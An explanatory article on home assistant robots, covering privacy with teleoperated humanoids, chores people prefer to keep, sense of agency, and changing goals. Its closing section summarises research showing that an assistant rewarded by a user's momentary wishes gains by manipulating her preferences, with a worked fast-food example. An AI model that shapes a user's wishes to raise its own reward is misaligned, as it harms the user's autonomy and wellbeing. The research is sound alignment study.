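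They mostly disagreed with that statement for the special-purpose robots and were mostly neutral for the humanoid. They were significantly more worried about using the humanoid than the alternative for dressing, managing medication and getting up and down stairs. Some participants blamed its blank black face. One compared it to a security camera and felt the robot would be gathering data about their family.

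Dressing was also one of the tasks for which more people preferred the humanoid. In the first study, 22 of the 40 chose it and 13 chose the special-purpose robot. In the second study, the same preference appeared among the people who had expressed the extra concern about privacy. This suggests that many people weigh privacy against good help rather than refusing a robot because of it.

The ratings may understate how strongly people would feel about a real robot in the room. Radka and colleagues told participants to assume that the robots had been extensively tested and approved by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. They also acknowledge that a picture can't show what it is like to share a room with a six-foot machine, or to need help with dressing every day.

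### Remote operators and recordings

Home robots had exposed people's private lives before humanoids went on sale. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images taken in 2020 by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had appeared in online groups. iRobot had shared the images with Scale AI, a company that pays people to label training data, and some of those workers had posted them. iRobot said the robots were development models and their users had agreed to send data back to the company.

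Contextual integrity helps explain why that agreement didn't settle the matter. The users had agreed to share the images with a company to improve a vacuum cleaner. When workers posted the images for one another, both the recipients and the terms were different.

Some humanoid robots now send live video to a person as part of their normal work. By October 2026, the robotics company 1X was selling its NEO humanoid for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had told reporters that operators would do most of the work at first.

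1X describes several protections. The Jerusalem Post reports that operators can't take control without the owner's approval and that the system can blur people so the operator doesn't see them. Owners can also set the hours when operators may connect and keep them out of rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms, according to Ynet's *NEO*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can opt out of some data collection and sharing. These claims come from the company itself, and Børnich accepts that a security breach is always possible.

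Børnich also acknowledges that NEO works better the more data its owner gives up. He describes this tradeoff between privacy and performance as a sliding scale in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

Tau Robotics offers its customers less choice. In the summer of 2026 it began a trial in San Francisco, open to 1,000 households, in which a humanoid robot cleans a home for $30 an hour (CBS News, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*). A person steers the robot, and its cameras record the home and what the residents do (Antipov, 2026, *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*). Customers can't switch the recording off during the cleaning. A booking doesn't show whether the customer is fine with the cameras or dislikes them but wants a cheap clean.

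An informal poll suggests that many people do mind outsiders learning about their household. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* asked the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that a human can control remotely and that learns from data in the home. Of the 870 people who answered, 340 (39%) called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and 48 (6%) were happy for it to train in their home. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. The respondents chose to take part and had only four strongly worded options, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The answers may also reflect unease about a stranger controlling the robot, not just about what the stranger can see.

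### What it costs to reveal less

**Processing on the device.** A robot that analyzes its camera images on its own computer doesn't have to send them anywhere, but at present this limits which chores it can do. According to Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, a third-party product summary, NEO's onboard computer handles basic behaviors, while most complex chores need an operator and a live camera link. This limit should ease as robots learn to do more by themselves. However, keeping the images on the robot doesn't stop it from telling a guest about the tablets.

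Limiting what a helper can sense can make it less useful. If the bedroom is off limits, the helper can't fetch a book from it and may not see enough of what the person is doing to guess what they need. Blurring people hides their faces and bodies, but it may make it harder for an operator to hand them something safely. Blurring only people also leaves the pill bottle on the nightstand visible.

Within a single chore, a helper can delete old observations with very little effect on its work. The NOPA helper uses only the initial state of the home, the current state, the person's latest action and its own current predictions, so it could discard everything else it had seen without changing what it does. Over several weeks, deletion has a larger effect, because a helper that forgets everything each night has to relearn which cup is the person's favorite. It could keep a short note about the cup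 and delete the video. But a note about medicine, such as "heart tablet at eight", contains the information the person wants to keep private.

A helper that asks before opening a drawer lets the person decide, but asking takes time and interrupts them. If it asks about every drawer, the person could find the forks just as easily themselves. The question can also reveal something private, for example if the helper asks in front of guests whether it may open the drawer with the tablets in it. If the owner instead approves each operator session, there are fewer interruptions, but the owner has to decide before knowing what the operator will see.

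### Could a goal include privacy?

A goal can include some limits on where the helper goes and what it opens. In the PDDL3 notation, a person could require the helper to stay out of the bedroom and leave the bedside drawer shut:

`(always (not (in helper bedroom)))`

`(always (closed bedside_drawer))`

A simulator can check both. A researcher could also add a penalty to the NOPA helper's formula, −*w*<sub>p</sub>*P*(*e*), where *P*(*e*) is the number of private places the helper would have to enter or open to reach subgoal *e*. Suppose fetching a book has a value of 5 without this penalty, so the helper would fetch it. If the book is in a private drawer and *w*<sub>p</sub> is 10, the value drops to −5, and the helper leaves the book for the person to get.

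However, this would protect very little in Online Watch-And-Help. The helper receives the full state of the home, including what is in the drawer, without having to go near it. Researchers would first have to restrict what the helper observes. They could then let it choose whether to look, and score that choice.

Contextual integrity also requires a record of who has learned what. The scene graph stores spatial relations, such as a plate being on a table, but has no edge for a guest knowing about Alice's tablets. A simulator could log every message and video stream, which would allow a predicate such as SENT(medicine_routine, guest). But the guest might work out the routine just by watching the helper bring Alice a glass of water and a small box at eight o'clock. And if Alice has already told the guest, the helper may do no harm by mentioning it.

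The conditions for sharing information are harder still to write down. A rule against telling anyone about the tablets needs an exception for the paramedic, and perhaps another for the son once Alice has agreed. Other households would need different exceptions. Shen and colleagues based their scenarios on American norms and had five researchers rate which actions were appropriate. For some actions, the raters disagreed with one another more than the models did. A single fixed penalty for each disclosure would hide that disagreement.

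The test would also have to continue after the chore was over. A Watch-And-Help episode ends as soon as the last plate is on the table, but a recording of the chore can last for years. The Roomba images became news two years after the robots took them.

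## When do people want to do the chore themselves?

Even a helper that stays out of every private drawer can annoy someone by laying a table they were looking forward to laying themselves. A placement goal is met no matter who moves the plate, and Puig and colleagues score their helpers by how much sooner the goal is met.

Suppose someone needs 100 steps to lay the table alone. If they share the work with the helper and finish in 50 steps, the speedup is 1. The speedup is also 1 if the helper does everything in 50 steps while the person watches. If the helper could do the whole job in 45 steps, taking over would score better than sharing.

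Zhang and colleagues also measure speedup in a simpler test, where the person wants to put two colored blocks together. They warn that a helper can incur large penalties if it commits to the wrong goal too early. A helper that guesses the right goal and takes over incurs no penalty. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) reports the share of completed tasks that the helper did, and marks a higher share as better. That measure suits someone who can't reach a high shelf, but not someone who enjoys the chore.

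### Why someone might object

| Reason | Example | Help that could still be welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Someone cooks to relax after work. | Washing up afterwards |
| Meaning | A father ices his daughter's birthday cake every year. | Fetching the icing sugar |
| Skill or rehabilitation | After a stroke, someone practices lifting cups with their weaker hand. | Standing by in case a cup slips |
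| Control | A parent wants to decide what goes into a child's lunchbox. | Packing what the parent chooses |
| Not being a burden | Someone who needs help with eating hates to keep a relative from their own meal. | Help from a machine |

Most of these are cases of procedural utility, meaning that people value doing the chore apart from its result. Rehabilitation is different because the person wants a result, a stronger hand, but a goal that specifies only where the cups should go can't describe it. The person may also find the practice slow and unpleasant, so a helper that takes over only disliked chores would still wrongly take over this one.

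Someone who insists on doing a chore because they don't want to burden their family might happily leave it to a robot.

### What people want robots to do

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a survey to choose the activities for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a household benchmark. They collected everyday activities from time-use surveys and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They recruited 1,461 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Respondents rated activities in batches of 50, from 1 to 10, for how much they wanted a robot to do each one for them. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings.

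Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with an overall mean of 5.16. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest. In a pilot, Li and colleagues also replaced "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" and found no significant difference, which suggests that the ratings depended more on the activities than on feelings about robots.

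An older survey, described in *Robot Companions* (2011), found a similar division. People most often wanted a robot for polishing windows and cleaning walls and ceilings. They most often refused one for babysitting and reading aloud, followed by watching a pet, acting as a butler and cooking.

The BEHAVIOR-1K survey could not have found most of those refusals. Before it began, Li and colleagues left out activities that their simulator could not support, including any that involved other people or live animals, and they also left out reading a book. These are some of the activities that people seem most likely to want to do themselves.

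The scale also has no negative ratings, so someone who gives an activity a 1 might see no benefit in having a robot do it or might strongly object. An average near 5 could mean that everyone is mildly interested, or that half the respondents are eager and half would hate the idea.

The benchmark uses the 909 highest-scoring activities, plus 91 from an earlier version. This makes it less likely to reward a robot for taking over something people enjoy. But the 909 are more than 40% of the activities surveyed, so the selection goes well beyond the most hated chores. Watch-And-Help's activities did not come from such a survey, and they include preparing a meal.

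### Feelings about a chore and time spent on it

*Why Automate This?* (Ray, Pang and colleagues, IASEAI conference proceedings, 2026) looked for reasons behind the ratings by combining them with data from the American Time Use Survey, which records how long people spend on different activities. Some respondents also rate how much happiness, meaning, pain, sadness, stress and tiredness they felt during three of the previous day's activities, on a scale from 0 to 6.

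Ray and colleagues sorted the robot survey's activities into the broader categories of the time-use survey, so that changing sheets became part of interior cleaning. They ranked the categories by how much people wanted to automate them, then compared that ranking with the categories' ranking on each of the other measures. A coefficient of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the table, † marks a result with *p* below 0.05.

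| Ranking compared with the wish to automate | Everyone | Women | Men | Middle income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Happiness | −0.36† | −0.27 | −0.36† | −0.29† |
| Meaning | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.31† |
| Pain | 0.30† | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Stress | 0.22 | 0.32† | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Sadness | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Tiredness | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

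People tended to want robots for activities that made them less happy or caused more pain, while how long an activity took made almost no difference. Preparing food and drink takes more time than any other household activity, yet it was the one people least wanted to automate. Cleaning up the kitchen ranked low for happiness and high for automation.

Women's priorities for automation were most clearly linked to stress, and men's to low happiness. Men gave higher priority than women did to automating the activities on which men spent relatively less time (a coefficient of −0.42). Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher than women did, while women ranked repairs and lawn care higher. Ray and colleagues suggest that people may want someone or something else to do these jobs.

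None of the coefficients was significant for people with high or low incomes, and only 2% of the robot survey's respondents had high incomes. Contrary to the main pattern, the activities that low-income people ranked higher for automation than the general population did also tended to be ones they ranked as more meaningful (0.32, *p* = 0.05). A helper therefore can't assume that people always want to do meaningful chores themselves.

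These links are modest. A coefficient of −0.36 means the happiness ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the automation ranking. Ray and colleagues ran 42 of these comparisons, counting the two other income groups, and six were significant. Chance alone would produce about two significant results if the tests were independent.

The result for time also needs care because "time spent" is an average over the whole population, including people who never do the activity. Golf averages about 0.02 hours a day on this measure, but almost three hours among those who play. The measure therefore depends heavily on how common an activity is, and people may still care how long a chore takes when they do it.

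The three sets of data also come from different people, so the links are between activities, not within individuals. They don't show whether someone who loves cooking is less willing to hand it over than someone who hates it, which would be more useful to know for a helper in a particular kitchen.

### Who is in control of the robot?

A person's sense of agency is their feeling of being in control of their actions and surroundings. A robot can weaken it even when the person is taking part throughout. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards objects. The arm's direction came from a blend of two commands:

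*a*<sub>output</sub> = *α* *a*<sub>robot</sub> + (1 − *α*) *a*<sub>user</sub>

The person steers the arm when *α* is 0. When it is 1, the robot chooses the direction, but the arm still moves only while the person is using the joystick. Higher values of *α* improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency, so the setting that left people feeling least in control would score best on performance alone.

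Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, compared four ways of running a household robot. Their 21 participants watched a video of the robot doing chores and read a description of each version. For each one, they answered six questions on a five-point scale about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility. Yang and colleagues then fitted a model to the average ratings:

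rating = 3.365 − 0.865*A* − 1.996*P* + 0.980*AP* + 1.250*R*

*A* is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, *P* is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and *R* is 1 if the user trusts that third party. Otherwise each is 0.

| Robot | *A* | *P* | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts alone | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
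| It acts alone, using the manufacturer's program | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 0 | 1 | 1.4, or 2.6 with trust |

The involvement of a third party affected people's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. When a third party was involved, making the robot autonomous changed the predicted sense of agency by only about 0.1 (−0.865 + 0.980). An autonomous robot that the user had taught preserved much more of the user's sense of agency than the manufacturer's autonomous version. Yang and colleagues identified trust from participants' written explanations and did not vary it in the experiment, so the figure of 1.250 for trust doesn't show that building trust would raise someone's sense of agency by that much.

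Participants also ranked the four robots for specific tasks. For watering plants and fetching mail, they mostly preferred the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they overwhelmingly gave first place to the robot they could steer themselves and last place to the fully autonomous one.

Feeding a dog and playing a board game with an ill mother came in between. The robot steered by the user was the most common first choice, but participants disagreed about the second choice. Some wanted a professional operator because a human would be involved, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. About a fifth of participants mentioned distrusting third parties, and everyone in that group ranked the robot they could teach above the professional operator.

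Here, too, some participants wanted to avoid being a burden. They ranked the professional operator lower for minor chores because they didn't want to waste that person's time. People may therefore still feel they are troubling someone when a stranger steers the robot.

Yang and colleagues' sample was small (18 women and three men, all aged 18 to 34), and the participants judged descriptions instead of using the robots. In most of the scenarios, the person was away from home or recovering from surgery and could not easily have done the chore by hand. The rankings are therefore better evidence of who people want in charge of a robot than of which chores they would rather do themselves.

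### When help makes people more independent

People who can't eat without help have a stronger reason to want a capable robot. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with mobility impairments tried several versions of a feeding robot. In the least autonomous version, the user decided how to pick up a piece of fruit, how to bring it to their mouth and when. In each of the other versions, the robot made one of these decisions.

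Participants did not clearly prefer more autonomy, even though they agreed that the least autonomous version took more effort than a fully autonomous one. The differences between versions were not statistically significant in this group or among eight more people who watched videos. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real preference. Karim (2023) cites several studies of feeding robots in which people did not always like full autonomy best.

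Even the least autonomous version did most of the feeding itself. One participant, who owned a robot arm without autonomous features, said he would need about 45 minutes to feed himself a single piece of fruit with it. Trials in the study took a minute and a half on average.

People can also do something themselves without controlling every movement. One participant with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. He also said that every little thing he could do on his own was very important to him, and that eating was a huge one. For him, independence seems to have meant eating without another person's help.

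Other feeding studies support this reading. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments rated a robot 4.5 out of 5 for independence, and the way they were currently fed 3.25. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues worked with a man who had long let only his mother feed him. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me."

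People who can complete a task by steering a robot may prefer that to letting the robot do it on its own. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot either manually or in a fully autonomous mode. The autonomous mode took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

People may want to do a chore themselves partly because they forgive their own mistakes more readily than a robot's. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) reports that users' satisfaction hardly depended on performance when they controlled a robot manually, but was highly sensitive to its errors when it acted alone. If so, some of the preference for manual control could disappear as robots become more reliable. Difficulty also matters. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier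 work in which people preferred more assistance on hard tasks, even though they had less control.

### Keeping one part of a chore

A person may want help with some parts of cooking but not others, so a single rating for the whole activity can be too coarse. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring User Preferences for Task Delegation and Proactivity in Assistive Meal Preparation*, asked 20 people which of 13 kinds of physical action they would give to a robot in the kitchen. Participants cast positive votes for actions they wanted help with and negative votes for those they preferred to do themselves. Each extra vote on the same action used up more of a fixed budget than the last, so participants had to save large votes for what mattered most to them.

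Pan and colleagues grouped participants by their skill and by how much they wanted to make their own decisions while cooking. Every group voted most strongly to hand over cleaning, with averages from 5.4 to 6.8. They preferred to taste, smell and touch the food themselves (−1.5 to −3.0). Opinions on manipulating the food varied more. Beginners (1.3) and one group of skilled cooks (1.2) were willing to hand it over, but two other groups were strongly against it (−2.8 and −3.0). One of those two groups had only two members, so its average means little.

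A helper given only the goal of putting dinner on the table can't tell which tasks people want to do themselves. It might do the cleaning, which nearly everyone wants it to do, but also season the sauce, which the person may have wanted to do.

### Can't the person just switch the helper off?

Someone who wants to cook could switch the helper off or send it to scrub the bathroom. This works well for whole chores, because once the person has divided them up, the helper's goal doesn't need to include a preference about who does what.

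Switching the helper off works less well when a person and the helper share a chore. A cook who wants to taste the sauce but not wash the pans needs the helper switched on and in the kitchen. The cook could give it one instruction at a time, but supervising every step would remove some of the benefit.

A helper that acts without being asked, the kind both versions of Watch-And-Help test, may take over a chore that someone wants to do themselves. When the online helper sees someone pick up a fork and goes to get a plate, it can't tell whether that person is laying the table for pleasure. The more clearly the person shows what they are doing, the sooner the helper starts doing it for them. They can switch it off, but by then it may have done the part they were looking forward to.

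A helper could ask before acting. Most of Pan and colleagues' participants wanted the robot to propose an action and wait for approval, partly because a quick question is little trouble. They were more willing to let it act without asking when the task was routine and the robot would stay out of their workspace. Asking would prevent many unwanted interventions, but a score based on speed gives the helper no reason to ask.

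### Giving a value to who acts

A reward function could include this want by attaching a value to each part of a chore that the person does:

score = 1 − 0.004*T* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *v<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>*

The first two terms are Watch-And-Help's reward for success after *T* steps. For each part *i* of the chore, *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the person does it and 0 if the helper does. The value *v<sub>i</sub>* is positive if the person wants to do that part themselves and negative if they would rather the helper did it.

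In an invented example, someone values seasoning the sauce at 0.10 and washing the pan at −0.05. Each job takes them 20 steps or the helper 10, and the rest of the meal takes 40 steps. The jobs happen one after the other.

| Who seasons | Who washes | Steps | Score without the new term | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Helper | Helper | 60 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
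| Person | Helper | 70 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Helper | Person | 70 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The best helper does both jobs if the new term is left out, but washes the pan and leaves the sauce alone if it is included. The simulated person in *Robots That Take Initiative* tries to minimize their own effort, and so behaves as if every *v<sub>i</sub>* were negative.

Votes like those in Pan and colleagues' study could be a starting point for these values, since they show what people want to keep doing themselves and how strongly. A researcher would still have to convert the votes into steps, perhaps by asking people how much longer they would wait for dinner in order to season it themselves.

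One number for each part of a chore can't represent every reason in the first table. A parent who wants control over the lunchbox may not care who packs it, so the reward would need a separate value for who decides. Someone else might want to contribute to the meal but not mind which part they do, so the value of each job would depend on whether they had already done another.

A helper also needs a place to record which chores people want to do themselves. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes organizing information about a goal around seven questions, one of which is who is responsible for pursuing it. An entry for dinner could assign the sauce to the person and the pans to the helper.

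### After months of use

Most people in these surveys were imagining a robot. They could say that they disliked scrubbing floors, but they had little basis for predicting what they would miss once they stopped cooking, or how they would feel about a helper after it had cooked many meals for them. Some of Pan and colleagues' participants said they wanted the robot to ask first for now, but expected to let it act without asking once they trusted it.

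The three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries suggests that experience may not always lead people to hand over more. Collier and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could adjust how much a robot assisted them. They chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it. But a few weeks with a robot arm may not show what people would want after living with a household helper for a year.

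A helper can also change who does the chores in a home. Ray and colleagues cite studies of robot vacuums in which men and children began to take on cleaning after the machine arrived. A survey beforehand might have recorded that they didn't want to clean.

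## What if the person changes their mind partway through?

People's wants can change while a helper is still acting on them. Suppose someone is laying the table for two, and their guest cancels when the helper is already carrying the second plate. Finishing the job sooner no longer does any good, because the person no longer needs that plate on the table.

When a person does something unexpected, it isn't always because they have changed their mind. The right response depends on what has changed:

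| What has changed | Example | What the helper has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the helper's guess | It expected the plates to go on the coffee table, but the person carries one to the kitchen table. | Correct the guess and keep using everything it has seen |
| The person's goal | The guest cancels, and the person decides to have a snack on the sofa. | Work out which of the person's earlier actions still matter |
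| What the person has time for | The helper makes the toast, so the person cooks something more ambitious. | Help with the new dish |
| What the person wants, because of the helper | It leaves biscuits on the counter every afternoon, and the person comes to expect them. | Decide whether the old wish or the new one counts |

Watch-And-Help tests only the first case, because Alice keeps the same goal throughout. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports a web experiment on that case with real people, who steered an avatar and shared a set of tasks with a virtual robot. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, apart from skipping tasks the person had finished. Another replanned whenever the person finished a task, and a third replanned as soon as it learned which task the person was heading for. Knowing the person's goal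 early improved the pair's performance and people's opinion of the robot. But the participants were only choosing what to do next, and the set of tasks stayed the same.

### How NOPA replaces its guesses

Puig and colleagues allow for changing goals in the mathematics behind NOPA, the online helper. Their model includes a goal transition function:

*p*(*g*′ | *s*, *g*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *s*′)

This function gives the probability that the person's next goal is *g*′, given their current goal *g*, the helper's action *a*<sub>H</sub>, and the state of the home before and after it. Because the helper's action is an input, the function could describe a person whose goal changes because of the help. But the tests use one goal per episode, and NOPA infers goals without using the function. Ten people also played the main agent in 40 trials, and each trial had a set task.

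NOPA keeps up to 20 guesses about the goal, each with a predicted plan for the person's next 15 steps. It discards a guess when the person does something outside the plan that goes with it. It draws 20 new guesses when none are left, or 15 steps after the last draw.

The helper draws new guesses about the person's goal as soon as the person does something that no remaining plan includes. This lets it recover from bad guesses, and it would also catch some changes of mind, such as when the person puts down the forks and walks to the television.

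The helper could take longer to detect other changes. Someone who stops laying the table and starts loading the dishwasher may still pick up forks, which fits both goals. As long as one guess remains, the helper doesn't draw new ones until the 15 steps are up. It may even become more confident in the meantime, because it judges how likely a plate is to be needed by the share of remaining guesses that include it. If the only one of the 20 guesses left is the abandoned goal, that share is 100%.

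New guesses can also be out of date. The neural network that proposes them has as its only input how the home differs from its starting state, so two plates that the person put on the table before changing their mind still suggest a goal with plates on the table. Puig and colleagues chose this input so that a network trained on people working alone would also work when a helper had changed the home. Each training episode had a single goal, so none included objects moved for a goal that was later abandoned.

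The cancelled dinner is harder still, because all 661 possible goals involve putting objects somewhere, and none means that the person wants nothing more. NOPA's penalty for changing the home might help, because it would give the helper a reason to return the second plate to the cupboard if the guesses stopped including it. Nobody in the tests changes their mind, so the results don't show how often any of this would happen.

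### Detecting a switch

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a robot that looks directly for changes of goal. A person and the robot take turns cooking one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. The robot has a large set of possible ways to make each recipe. It keeps up to three guesses about which past actions still matter, and when none of them fits any recipe, it concludes that the person has switched recipes.

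The robot then disregards actions from before the switch, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the remaining ones and the latest action all fit a single recipe. Suppose someone has washed lettuce and chopped vegetables for a salad, then reaches for stock to make a stew. The robot would disregard the lettuce washing but keep the chopping, which is useful for both dishes.

From then on, the robot prefers steps that many recipes share. Neither cook can repeat a step, so the person is left with the more distinctive ones, which reveal what they are making.

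In simulation, Ghose and colleagues tried all 870 ways of switching from one recipe to another. The simulated cook switched at most once and, in one version, made a mistake at 10% of steps. After a switch, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner than it did with an older method that relies on the person's most recent actions, and the robot and cook wasted fewer steps. When the cook didn't switch, the robot settled on the right recipe at about the same point with either method, so looking for switches doesn't seem to have delayed it much.

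The only participant in the test on a physical robot was one of the researchers. The researcher began a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the change and went on to fetch oatmeal and add fruit, while the older method didn't adjust until the final step. The test shows that the method can run on a real robot, but it provides little evidence about how people change their minds. The researcher switched at a set moment, made no mistakes and named each action aloud. A real cook might pause to check for yogurt, and the method has no way to represent waiting.

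Often the person will just tell the helper. In three of the "Prompt Shift" tasks in *MotorMind* (2026), the instruction changes while a robot arm is carrying an object to its destination. The robot has to continue from there instead of starting again. *CIRRA* (2026) argues that existing household benchmarks mostly assume predefined goals, and introduces CHIRP, a text-based benchmark in which new requests arrive while a robot is partway through a household job. The robot has to fit each request into its current plan without repeating work.

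If the person asks for the change aloud, the helper doesn't have to detect it, but may still not know what to do about the earlier work. Someone who says "let's use the wine glasses" may want the water glasses put away or may want both.

### When help changes what the person does next

A person may also change their goal because the helper has given them more time. Patel and Chernova, in *Robots That Take Initiative*, propose a way to measure help that includes this. Each goal the person completes has a value, which can depend on things like how hungry they are. Each action has a cost, which can reflect effort and also how much the person enjoys doing it. The benefit of the robot is

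benefit = Δ*V* − Δ*C*

where Δ*V* is the change in the total value of completed goals and Δ*C* is the change in total cost. Both are changes from what would have happened without the robot.

In one of their examples, a busy person always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. When a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette. Here is the same breakfast with invented numbers, ignoring any cost of the robot's own actions:

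| | Value | Cost to the person | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick breakfast, no robot | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Quick breakfast with the robot | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Omelette with the robot | 14 | 5 | 9 |

The robot's benefit is 3 if the person sticks to scrambled eggs and 5 if they make the omelette. A test whose fixed goal is scrambled eggs would count the omelette as a failure.

Patel and Chernova prove that a robot optimized for people's recorded goals can do no better than the best robot that allows for such changes, because the second robot could do anything the first does. The first does worse whenever the person moves on to goals that it doesn't serve as well as possible. If the help doesn't affect the person's goals, the two do equally well.

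The experiments use HOMER+, a dataset of daily routines in three simulated households. The robot moves objects without being asked, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, determines how the simulated person reacts. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl on the counter when the person was planning to eat at the table, the person can accept this, undo it by putting the bowl back, or redirect it by carrying the bowl to the table straight away. A second simulated person follows a script without reacting and collects the bowl from the counter at the usual time.

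The F1 score counts how many of the person's usual actions the robot saved, how many of its moves they had to undo or correct, and how many usual actions it missed:

F1 = 2 × saved ÷ (2 × saved + wrong + missed)

A robot that saves 30 actions, gets 20 wrong and misses 50 scores 60 ÷ 130, or about 0.46. Patel and Chernova tested two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, and their own, called GAP:

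| Method | Fixed recordings | Scripted person | Person who reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |
| GAP | – | 0.452 | 0.388 |
| A robot that knows the person's next moves | – | 0.651 | 0.617 |

Both earlier methods did far worse once their actions had consequences, and the person's reactions are only part of the reason. Almost nine-tenths of SLaTe-PRO's drop already appeared with the scripted person. A misplaced object leaves the home in a state that the robot's training data didn't cover, which can lead to more mistakes. The robots also retrained every five days on records that included their own moves. Reactions mattered much more for STREAK, which gave the person so much to undo that they took about 160% more actions than they would have without it.

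GAP saved the person who reacted 17.7% of their usual actions, after subtracting the extra actions needed to undo its mistakes. This figure leaves out another 11.7% of actions that the person still had to do, but with the object in an unexpected place. If looking for each of those objects took as much effort as about one and a half ordinary actions, the saving would disappear.

Each time the person acts, GAP checks whether they are continuing a goal, starting another or doing something unclear. It can keep up to three goals open at once, and it closes a goal that has gone too long without a matching action. It also becomes less likely to repeat a move that the person has just rejected.

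The experiments don't test a case like the omelette, though, because the simulated person can sometimes bring a later goal forward but can't adopt one that isn't in the recorded routine. Δ*V* therefore stays close to zero. The experiments also count every action equally, whether the person is moving a spoon or a frying pan. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check the language model's reactions, and that modeling how goals adapt to a robot would require following people over a long period. The results are good evidence that fixed recordings make these robots look better than they are, but much weaker evidence about what people do with the time a robot saves them.

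Researchers still use such recordings. In *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026) tested their helper on HOMER+ without letting the person react. Its mean F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for SLaTe-PRO, though Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the score differently. They also made a version of the dataset in which people, pets and toddlers move things for reasons unrelated to the current activity. This is useful because a helper that watches for changes of mind shouldn't infer a new goal when a dog knocks over a cup.

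### Which Alice should the assistant serve?

So far, the helper's job has been to find out what the person wants now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether that is always the right aim. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food.

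An assistance game normally gives Alice one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues instead give her a different reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, for each state of mind *θ*. Her state of mind can change over time, and the assistant's actions can influence it. The same dinner may then score well with one Alice and badly with another, so someone has to decide which of them counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

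| Whose judgment counts | Should the assistant order the fast food? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at each moment | Yes | The assistant gains by making her easier to please. |
| Alice at the end, looking back | Yes, if she ends up glad of it | The assistant can use any means to win her over. |
| Alice at the start | No | It holds her to old wishes even if she has good reason to change them. |
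| Alice as she would have become without the assistant | Only if she would have changed her mind anyway | The assistant can't aim to help her develop better wishes than those. |
| Alice at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how her wishes develop | Only if her later wishes stay as they would have been | The assistant may be able to do very little. |
| Alice now, ignoring everything later | Yes | The assistant can't plan ahead, and may still influence her. |
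| One Alice chosen as the right one | It depends on the choice | Someone has to choose. |
| Every possible Alice | Only if none of them thinks it worse than inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option left. |

The first answer may seem the most respectful, but it can reward manipulation. Suppose Alice currently values a healthy dinner at 2. The assistant could spend one evening soothing her worries about her health, which she would rate at −5 at the time. After that, she would enjoy fast food every evening and value it at 5. The totals over different periods are:

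| Evenings | Healthy dinners | Soothing her worries, then fast food |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 140 |

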